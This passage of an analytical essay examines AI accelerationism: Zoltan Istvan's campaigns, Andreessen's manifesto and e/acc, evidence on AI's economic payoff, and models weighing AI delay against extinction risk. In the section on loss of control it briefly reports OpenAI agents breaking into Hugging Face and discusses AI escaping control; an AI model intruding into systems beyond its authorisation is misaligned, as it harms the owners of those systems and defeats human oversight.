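| President, 2020 primaries | Republican | Some states | 0.07% of the vote |
| Governor of California, 2026 primary | Democrat | Withdrew | None |

The 2018 primary is the best test, because every Californian voter could choose him, and about 0.2% did. Even this result is hard to interpret, because he was one of 27 candidates and stood for a party that rarely wins elections in California. He also campaigned for a basic income funded by leasing out federal land, which had little to do with science.

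The Transhumanist Party did not get a candidate onto any state's ballot in three US presidential elections, so its results are better evidence about its organisation than about whether voters reject technology parties in general. Team Mirai, a technology party in Japan, has won seats in the country's parliament, where some seats are allotted by proportional representation. Istvan got the publicity he wanted, but it is hard to trace any increase in research funding to his campaign.

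### Istvan as a Democrat

In April 2025 Zoltan Istvan entered the race for governor of California as a Democrat, although he told the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto that he was a libertarian who considered a basic income necessary. He set out his policies in *Issues*, a campaign web page from May 2025. He forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence that year, that manufacturers would build tens of millions of humanoid robots in 2026, and that robots would replace half of California's workers by 2030. The forecast for 2026 was never plausible, because manufacturers shipped only thousands of humanoid robots in 2025.

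Istvan promised every Californian home a humanoid robot, free or on lease, within four years. He also promised a basic income, funded mainly by taxing the labour of robots and AI. He had left the question of funding open in 2016. The tax might not raise enough. He did not say how large the income would be, but even $500 a month for 30 million citizens would cost $180 billion a year, more than half of the state's budget.

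The plank on existential risk had disappeared, although Istvan had become much more worried about AI. Liron Shapira interviewed him for *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence* about four months before the June 2026 primary. Istvan put the chance that AI kills most people at 50% or more, probably within a decade. He credited his change of mind to studying AI ethics at Oxford. His reason for the figure was that it was impossible to know which way things would go. But not knowing which of two outcomes will happen doesn't make them equally likely, so the figure is better evidence of his alarm than of the risk.

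Istvan told Shapira that he wanted to push AI forward and beat China, but to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until humans could control it or merge with it. He fully supported an international treaty with a "pause button", though he thought world leaders were too egotistical to agree to one. His position depends on distinguishing useful AI from superintelligence. Companies make each new model more capable across many tasks at once, so a government would need a measurable threshold at which to stop them, and Istvan did not offer one.

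When Shapira asked why he did not campaign on extinction, Istvan replied that the subject loses votes, and that voters liked a basic income until they learned why they might need it. He had recently questioned 33 people at a mall in Santa Monica, and most worried about the cost of living and homelessness. This is thin evidence for his claim, which he never tested at the polls. He ended his campaign on 24 February 2026, more than three months before the primary, because he did not think he was competitive enough.

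## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

Istvan wanted governments to stop AI companies before they built superintelligence, but effective accelerationists reject any stopping point. They set out their reasons in blog posts in 2022, and in October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a more conventional version, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". These texts contain most of the case for unconditional acceleration.

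A Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that had adopted AI risk as a cause. "Accelerationism" goes back to the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a force that remakes society under its own momentum. In a March 2023 conversation with Andreessen, transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023), Beff Jezos recalled that the founders had met in Twitter's audio chats and bonded over attacking effective altruists and AI safety. In December 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips.

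Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI companies. He openly sympathized with the movement. 404 Media noticed that he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, and his manifesto lists Beff Jezos and another of the founders, bayeslord, first among its "patron saints".

### Growth and markets

Andreessen (2023) begins *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by arguing that only technology can sustain economic growth. An economy can also grow by adding people or using more natural resources, but populations are shrinking and resources are limited. Most economists would accept the core of this empirical claim. Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that technical change accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour between 1909 and 1949. Andreessen's further claim that "everything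 good is downstream of growth" is a slogan, since people had families, friends and music for thousands of years before growth accelerated.

The growth argument is about technology as a whole, so it doesn't show that frontier AI in particular should arrive sooner or without rules. During the decades Solow studied, the United States introduced federal safety rules for aircraft and new drugs, and its economy kept growing.

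Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But the estimate is an average over many past innovations and doesn't show who receives the other 98%. On the podcast Capitalisn't, the economist Daron Acemoglu agreed that we owe our prosperity to technology, but argued that how people share the gains depends on how technology changes and on the rules and norms that govern employers. The 2% figure also supports public funding of research, a conclusion Andreessen doesn't draw. The standard economic argument is that companies will do too little research if they capture so little of its value.

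He argues that technology that raises productivity must raise pay, because markets pay workers according to their marginal productivity (what one more worker adds to output). But a machine can raise average output per worker while reducing what an extra worker adds. In Britain, output per worker grew much faster than real wages for decades during the early Industrial Revolution. Workers gained enormously in the end, so he is right about the long run. He also rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". This is his biggest disagreement with the techno-progressives.

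Andreessen's case for markets comes from Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge of what people want is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and no planner can collect it. Prices bring it together, and a seller who misjudges the buyers has to change or close. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) make a similar argument from biology. They cite Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members vary more, and infer that regulators who suppress variety make a civilisation less able to adapt. They add that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system and can't observe enough of it to steer it.

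This argument is also empirical, and for ordinary products the evidence strongly favours it. But it holds only if the people harmed by a mistake can punish the company that made it, and if enough of society survives to learn from it. A company that buys an AI model can switch suppliers if the model performs badly, but people who aren't customers have no such option, even if someone uses the model to design a pandemic that kills them. Selection among variants also depends on some surviving when others fail. There is only one human civilisation, so Fisher's theorem is no reassurance about an experiment that could destroy it.

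### Intelligence and the cost of delay

Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver". He argues that intelligence improves every other activity, so more of it will speed up progress in medicine, energy and everything else. This claim sets AI apart from other technologies, and it is the least tested of his empirical claims. More intelligence helps most where a shortage of ideas is holding people back, and less where they are waiting for a clinical trial, a building permit or somebody's approval.

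After promising cures, he makes the moral claim that has drawn most attention, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing a life-saving AI from existing is "a form of murder". The first part could well be true, and economists have tried to weigh the lives lost to delay against the risk of catastrophe. The second part is rhetoric, because most moral codes distinguish between killing someone and failing to develop a cure. A voter who prefers to spend public money on schools is not a murderer. Even without that distinction, the argument doesn't automatically favour speed, because we would also have to count the people killed by AI that arrived before anybody could control it.

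### Regulation that protects incumbents

Andreessen made his argument about regulatory capture in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he described warnings about AI as a moral panic and divided the people behind them into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The terms come from alcohol prohibition in America, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers profited from. He suspected that people sincerely worried about AI would supply the moral case for licences, which a few large companies would use to keep out competitors.

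Regulation can favour large companies because compliance has fixed costs, which are a much heavier burden for a company with ten employees than for one with ten thousand. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to license the most capable models, and his company would have been among the first to get a licence.

But legislators can exempt start-ups from the rules they write. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers only developers who train models with enormous amounts of computing power, and it reserves its heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies can also capture a government to prevent regulation, which Andreessen's argument leaves out. The capture argument is therefore a good reason to examine who drafts a rule and whom it exempts, but it doesn't show that frontier AI needs no rules.

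### The argument from physics

The founders of e/acc wanted to base it on something more fundamental than economics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about the origin of life. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Matter that an outside source of energy drives, as the sun drives the earth, tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and gives it off as heat.
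2. Life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a capitalist civilisation does it better still.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations.
4. So people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The first step relies on a physics result about reversibility. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, the probability of a process divided by the probability of the same process running backwards is exp(Q/kT), where Q is the heat released and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat is therefore very hard to reverse. But the formula compares a process only with its own reversal, not with other possible futures. It can't be used to predict whether a forest will grow or burn, for example, since both processes release heat and are practically irreversible.

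The fourth step fails even if the first three are right, because we can't infer what people ought to do from what nature tends to do without a further moral premise. A reader commenting on the post illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. Some accelerationists reply that resisting the universe is futile. But if nobody can slow AI down, the movement is unnecessary, and if somebody can, whether they should is still a moral question.

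The argument also has implications most voters would not want. The two founders write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to leave the human body to spread to the stars. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concludes that, if we take AGI seriously, their aim amounts to replacing humanity with machines. Andreessen doesn't share this aim; he thinks machines work for people, and he wants a human population of 50 billion or more. He and Verdon want the same government policies this decade, but they disagree about whom those policies should benefit.

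### What AI had delivered by 2026

Software is the best place to test the economic promises, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

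| Stage of work | Increase after adopting every generation of tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved batches of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The number of new apps also rose in most of the app stores the economists studied, but total use of new apps did not. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code, fit it into a product and decide to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For example, if code and human effort counted equally at some stage and human effort stayed fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at that stage by only about 26%.

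Other studies point to the same bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. They did so only after about nine months of use, and requests for code review then exceeded what the reviewers could handle. The code was no more likely to need fixing afterwards. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable jump in activity when open-source projects began using AI. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19% on code they knew well. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the trial is weak evidence about the present.

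Company earnings show a similar gap. Most firms the consultancy McKinsey surveyed in 2025 were using AI, but only a minority reported any effect on their operating earnings. Andreessen could fairly answer that earnings are the wrong measure, because if innovators keep only 2% of the value, most of the benefit should show up as cheaper or better products. But then people should be using more of the new software, and so far they aren't.

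Mathematics offers better support for his view of intelligence. In July 2025 experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The competition's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own. The problems already had solutions, so solving them showed ability but didn't add to mathematical knowledge. In May 2025 AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, had found a new way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers. It uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than a famous method from 1969 needs, and anyone can check the algebra.

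Checking that a result is new is harder. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had in fact done a useful literature search. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that the solutions it found were already in print.

In biology, only experiments can confirm a result, and they take time. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a deadly scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over twelve weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. The trial mainly tested safety, and only a larger one can establish that the drug works. Insilico had picked the molecule by 2021 and has spent most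 of the years since on testing, which a more capable model would not have shortened by much.

Some of the benefits in these cases can come from AI that already exists, while others need faster frontier research. Mathematics clearly needs better models, because a proof doesn't have to wait for patients or customers. Programmers have also gained from each new generation of tools, but extra reviewers and time to reorganise their work would now help them ship more software. Rentosertib needs an efficient regulator and money for trials. A government could therefore pursue much of what the manifesto promises without speeding up the next frontier model. Andreessen's strongest reply is that nobody knows in advance which cure will need that model.

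### Safety rules and the loss of control

Critics of the manifesto point out that many technologies became safe partly because governments regulated them. The United States began setting federal safety standards for cars in 1966, and deaths per 100 million vehicle miles have since fallen from 5.5 to about 1.3. An accelerationist can correctly reply that the rate had been falling for decades before 1966, and that better roads and hospitals helped. But seat belts and crash tests also saved lives, and people kept buying cars under the new rules.

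Andreessen's best counterexample is nuclear power. Air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than reactors do, so countries that burned coal because they feared reactors probably lost lives as a result. But he is wrong that the precautionary principle was invented to stop nuclear power. It grew out of West German air pollution laws in the 1970s. Nuclear power also shows the harm of excessive caution about a danger that engineers understood fairly well, and they do not have that understanding of AI systems that might escape control.

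The manifesto has no argument about that danger. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign", next to "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but then says the people who hold those ideas suffer from resentment. The AI researcher Gary Marcus complained in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees. Axios said in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) that he overreached near the end, where he lists his enemies.

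He had given an answer of sorts in his June essay, which Shin (2023) quotes. He argued that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system can pursue a goal without being alive. Chess programs do when they play to win, and so did the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The worry is about what a capable system does in pursuit of an objective its makers specified badly, and the toaster comparison doesn't address that.

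The e/acc movement's better answer is that concentrated power is the greater danger. If governments restrict AI to a few approved laboratories, whoever controls those laboratories could dominate everyone else, whereas many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. This is a serious argument against some forms of regulation, but it works only if the owners of AI systems can control them and defence is at least as easy as attack. Whether defence is that easy against biological weapons is in doubt, and that doubt is the starting point for advocates of defensive acceleration.

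Critics also point out that Andreessen's firm profits when AI companies grow and that Verdon sells AI hardware. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as thin philosophical cover for the technology industry's usual impulses. Andreessen also accuses the "bootleggers" of having a financial motive. Such a motive doesn't make an argument wrong, but Andreessen's matters where he asks readers to trust his judgement, as when he assures them that their fears are unwarranted.

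### From manifesto to lobbying

Andreessen called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) disagreed the next day in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, and events have since supported his view. Andreessen already had access to Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, who had invited him to an AI forum that same month, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

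Andreessen soon tied his case more closely to American leadership. *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), in which Andreessen Horowitz presented his talk at a summit that March, argued that a richer and safer world is possible only if America leads. That July, Andreessen and Horowitz's *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) named bad government policy as the main threat to start-ups and called American technological supremacy a "first class political issue". It used the regulatory-capture argument, which let one of Silicon Valley's largest investors speak for small companies. Both men endorsed Donald Trump that month.

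By 2026 the firm was one of the most influential voices on AI in Washington. Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of Andreessen, cites a February Bloomberg report that White House officials and Republican advisers in Congress call the firm before acting on AI. A former official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist effectively had a veto over proposed rules, which the White House denies. The profile also cites a New York Times report that the firm and its founders have given over $115 million in the current election cycle, more than any other disclosed donor. Some of that money went to Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC. Andreessen also sits on the president's science and technology council and advises the Pentagon. This access leaves him well placed to practise regulatory capture, which the manifesto lists among its enemies.

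Andreessen showed little sign of softening his position in the first half of 2026. On 1 January his firm reissued the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto. In April he dismissed stories of AI job losses as "all fake" and predicted a jobs boom. But he had begun to talk about workers less warmly than in the manifesto, which promised that technology would increase the need for human work. Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* reports that in May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a bot will redo a design a dozen times without getting annoyed, and never gets sick or complains to the personnel department. He also said programmers with AI were working longer hours than ever.

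Rogan then asked Andreessen to sell AI to the public. According to Spider's Web, Andreessen stammered for half a minute before returning to the manifesto's image of AI as an alchemy that turns sand into thought. He gave no example of what it would do for the listener.

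## How much risk faster AI is worth

Marc Andreessen claims that slowing AI will lead to deaths. Several philosophers and economists have tried to quantify the tradeoff, weighing the people who die, or never live, because a helpful technology comes late against the chance that the same technology, coming early, kills everybody. Some of their answers imply that a tiny gain in safety justifies a delay of millions of years, while others imply that people should accept a risk of extinction above 90%. Most of the difference comes from whom they count and how they value extra years of life and extra income.

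### Delay and the far future

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-founded IEET with James Hughes, gave the largest estimate of the loss from delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that an advanced civilisation could spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If each lived about a century, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

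Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants humanity to settle the stars soon has a far stronger reason to make sure it happens at all, even though this argument looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Let P be the probability that humanity survives to settle the stars, and L the number of years the resulting civilisation lasts. Its expected value is proportional to P × L. A delay of D years lowers this to P × (L − D), while extinction removes all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so L could be a billion, while policy can change D by only years or decades. Raising P by one percentage point is then worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

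The same arithmetic applies to the founders of effective accelerationism, who want intelligence to spread to the stars. They should put safety ahead of speed, unless they think machines that replaced humanity would do just as well.

The result depends heavily on L. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that people who think the present is very dangerous often assume that later centuries will be safe. If humanity instead faces a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to last only about ten more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth about ten years of delay, which is still a lot but no longer astronomical. Bostrom's conclusion also requires us to care about people who may never exist, and to care nearly as much about the distant future as about the present.

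### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists usually give the far future less weight. *The AI Dilemma*, by Charles Jones of Stanford, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. It circulated as a working paper in 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024.

In his first model, a society runs the AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at rate g and reaches c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today. Each year carries a risk δ of extinction, so the probability of surviving is e^(−δT). The society chooses T to maximise its chance of surviving multiplied by u(c), the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from their consumption. It should keep going until

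v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year with the AI adds g to consumption and costs each person a fraction δ of their life, so the society should stop once lives are worth too much to gamble.

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. This means the average American would accept a single 1% risk of death in return for consuming 6% more for life.

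He then assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio g/δ is 10, so the society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the shape of the utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Being dead is assigned a value of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and so how averse people are to gambling for more.

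If γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, to raise v by 4. This takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the cumulative risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), about one in three. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 (with today's consumption set at 1) and reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. The society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% cumulative risk of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years.

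If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the ratio g/δ falls to 5, which is below today's value of 6, so the society should never switch the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Nobody could detect the difference between them in practice, yet it determines whether the society gets 40 years of very rapid growth or none.

### Longer lives change the result

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts AI. In this model, AI can also cut the death rate. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones calculates the highest risk of extinction that society should accept for faster growth, with and without a doubling of life expectancy to 200 years.

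| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is hardly better than fast growth, because utility can never exceed ū however rich people become. A person who already lives comfortably gains little from a thousand more houses. This is a problem for accelerationists who argue mainly from abundance, since even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above a few per cent.

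Accelerationists have a much better argument in medicine than in growth. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so the two can be weighed directly, whereas extra consumption adds less and less utility as people get richer. But the argument needs AI to do far more than improve drug development, because Jones's result assumes that AI permanently halves everyone's death rate.

In Jones's models, giving more weight to the future makes a society more careful if AI only makes people richer. Surprisingly, if AI also doubles lifespans, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations live longer too. This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. A society that cared so much about later generations would do better to wait until it could build AI more safely, since a few decades' delay would do those generations almost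 no harm. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety research is still lowering the risk, but he doesn't include that option in his models.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added safety progress during a pause to Jones's model. In August 2025 he reported that his code had settled on locally best pauses and missed better ones, an error that a policymaker relying on the original table could not easily have noticed. With the corrected code, some pauses are worthwhile in the model.

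Jones's models also imply that rich and poor people should disagree about how much risk to accept. A year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to a poor person than to a rich one, so the poor have more reason to accept risk in exchange for growth. By this reasoning, the people who decide how fast to build frontier AI should be among the most cautious, since most of them are very rich.

### Counting only people alive today

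In 2003 Bostrom noted that the case for safety is weaker on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist in any case. This view treats a delayed cure as a harm to everyone who dies waiting for it, but does not hold that anyone is wronged if future people never exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom works out what this implies for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that shared human goals to be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

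His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Building superintelligence therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone, so the gamble is worthwhile at any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

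"Never" is an easy alternative to beat, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let p be the current risk, r the rate at which research shrinks it, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the death rate afterwards. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

rp > m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is the risk that another year of research removes. The right side is the cost of that year: the share of people who die waiting, multiplied by the chance that superintelligence would have saved them, less the few who would have died anyway. Starting from a risk p₀, the best waiting time is

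t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Suppose research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's formula gives no wait at all if the risk starts at 5%, eight months if it starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

He presents these short waits as fairly robust, but some cases change a great deal when he adjusts his assumptions. For example, if the risk is 50% and research reduces it by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the best choice becomes waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. Adding a modest dislike of gambling with one's lifespan makes the best wait a little over four years.

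Bostrom's death rate is a more serious problem. He sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, because a constant death rate of one in 40 gives an average remaining life of 40 years. But most deaths come late in life, and the actual world death rate is about 0.7%. His figure therefore makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. With the actual rate in his formula, the eight-month wait becomes almost twelve years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged. Aging has much less effect over a shorter wait. If the risk starts at 5% and research halves it every year, using the actual rate raises the best wait from about seven months to almost two and a half years.

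### Moving fast, then pausing

In his more elaborate models, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster during the pause, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then take time before releasing it widely. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build it without delay and then pause for about 16 months, which brings the launch almost four years earlier than it would otherwise come.

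This is the most sophisticated argument for accelerating frontier research, and it depends on two assumptions. One is that safety research would remove risk at a rate of 70% a year just after AGI arrives, compared with 5% or 10% a year before. Bostrom has a plausible reason for expecting a jump but no data on its size. The other is that somebody will be able to order the pause. He concedes that competition makes this harder and that the leading company is only months ahead. A government that follows the first part of his plan by speeding up research, without gaining any power to delay a release, makes the later pause more difficult.

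He also warns that a badly designed pause could push research into military or secret programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when it resumes. He therefore declines to derive a policy from the models. Some readers were less cautious. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*, 2026) under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", though he also noted that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

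### The dispute over whom to count

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had long admired Bostrom's work but was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom left the question of future generations to later work that may never appear. He suspects that Bostrom will disown the policy conclusions when challenged, while others keep using them.

Bostrom distanced himself from the conclusions of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when readers challenged him on the forum LessWrong, where he had posted it. He told them that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He was studying one part of a more complicated morality, which might resemble a parliament where several moral views each have some votes. In a parliament, the view with the largest numbers doesn't automatically win, but it could dominate if the views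 were added together. Under his 2003 assumptions, even if future people counted only a thousandth as much as present people, reducing risk by one percentage point would still be worth a 10,000-year delay.

One reader objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a good objection to using the person-affecting view alone. Another reader replied that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. That is true, but families include children, and many parents would refuse centuries of life if it meant a high risk to their children's lives. Bostrom answers that people love their parents as well, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. It doesn't cancel out for grandchildren who are not yet born, because his model excludes them.

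Bostrom's simple model treats a 97% risk that everybody alive today dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of them, with long lives for the rest. Jones makes the same assumption but acknowledges that many people would see the two as different. Hardly anyone would approve of a medical programme that killed 97 people in every hundred to give the other three 1,400 years each. The model treats the two cases as equal because it adds up years of life without accounting for how people obtain them.

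Häggström also doubts that ordinary people want what the model assumes. He guesses that someone offered a chance to live to 1,000 would not accept a 95% risk of being killed in 2030, or even a 1% risk. Bostrom allows for some reluctance by giving later years less value, using a formula that researchers fitted to people's choices about ordinary lifespans. Before any discounting, a person with 40 years left who followed this formula would accept a coin toss between dying today and living another 105 years. Many people would refuse, and nobody knows how they would feel about 1,400 years.

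Finally, Häggström argues that developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because nobody can opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said he was analysing the trade-offs for whoever makes the decision, without saying who that should be. That describes the paper fairly, but it leaves most of the problem for a democratic government to solve. Requiring consent also has a drawback, because some of the people who die during the wait would have voted to take the risk.

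### When speed lowers the total risk

So far, speed has brought both benefits and risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster growth can lower the total risk of extinction even when it raises it in the short run. Aschenbrenner wrote the first version in 2020, before he worked at OpenAI.

The argument starts from the claim that halting technological progress is also dangerous. A world with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses faces some risk every year, and if it stays at that level of technology for long enough, it will eventually suffer a catastrophe it doesn't survive. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly risks in all future years. If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, then doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each dangerous level, and so halves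 H. For example, 50 years at 0.2% a year add up to a risk of about 10%, and 25 years to about 5%.

Their second reason is that richer societies spend more on safety. As people consume more, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Risk can therefore rise as a society develops dangerous technologies, then fall once it is rich enough to control them. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

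The argument works well for risks that build up with time, such as nuclear war, but less well for risks that come from taking a particular step. If building superintelligence carries a 10% risk whenever we do it, hurrying doesn't reduce that risk, and increases it if there is less time to test each model. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power k. Then H is proportional to speed to the power k − 1, so acceleration lowers H if k is less than 1 and raises it if k is greater than 1. Aschenbrenner and Trammell also consider acceleration across the whole economy, including the technologies that protect people. A policy that speeds up frontier AI alone could bring the danger forward without speeding up the means of controlling it.

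In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk from AI against the other dangers that accumulate while humanity waits for AI to become safer. In the model, humanity should launch AI once waiting raises the chance of success by no more, proportionally, than the other dangers reduce it. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. He also found that developers who cared only about their own survival would take larger risks than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques might just lead them to launch sooner.

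The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord questions the value of speeding up progress in general in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Suppose we could move all of history forward by a year, so that everything that would have happened in 2050 happened in 2049. If something outside our control, such as the ageing of the sun, fixes the date of humanity's end, we gain an extra year at the most advanced level we ever reach. But if our own technology causes the end, the end comes a year earlier too. We then reach the same final level, spend no more time there, and lose a year at today's level. Whether progress in general is worth advancing therefore depends on what eventually destroys us, which nobody knows. Ord would rather change which technologies we develop than how soon we develop all of them.

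His argument undermines the claim that faster progress obviously benefits humanity as a whole. It doesn't refute Bostrom's 2026 paper, because a person who is ill now benefits from an early cure whatever happens in a million years.

### A year's delay, worked through

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.73%, die each year. Suppose for simplicity that AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, and that only people alive today count. During a year's delay, 0.73% of them would die, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points. Likewise, a government that brings AI forward by a year benefits these people only if doing so adds less than about 0.73 points to the risk.

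Changing one assumption at a time gives the following thresholds.

| Change to the example | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.73 points |
| AI prevents only half of all deaths | 0.37 points |
| AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone if it arrives now | 0.37 points |
| AI cures diseases but doesn't slow ageing | 0.27 points |
| Other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, which AI would end | 0.83 points |
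| AI also raises growth from 2% to 10% a year | 2.1 points |
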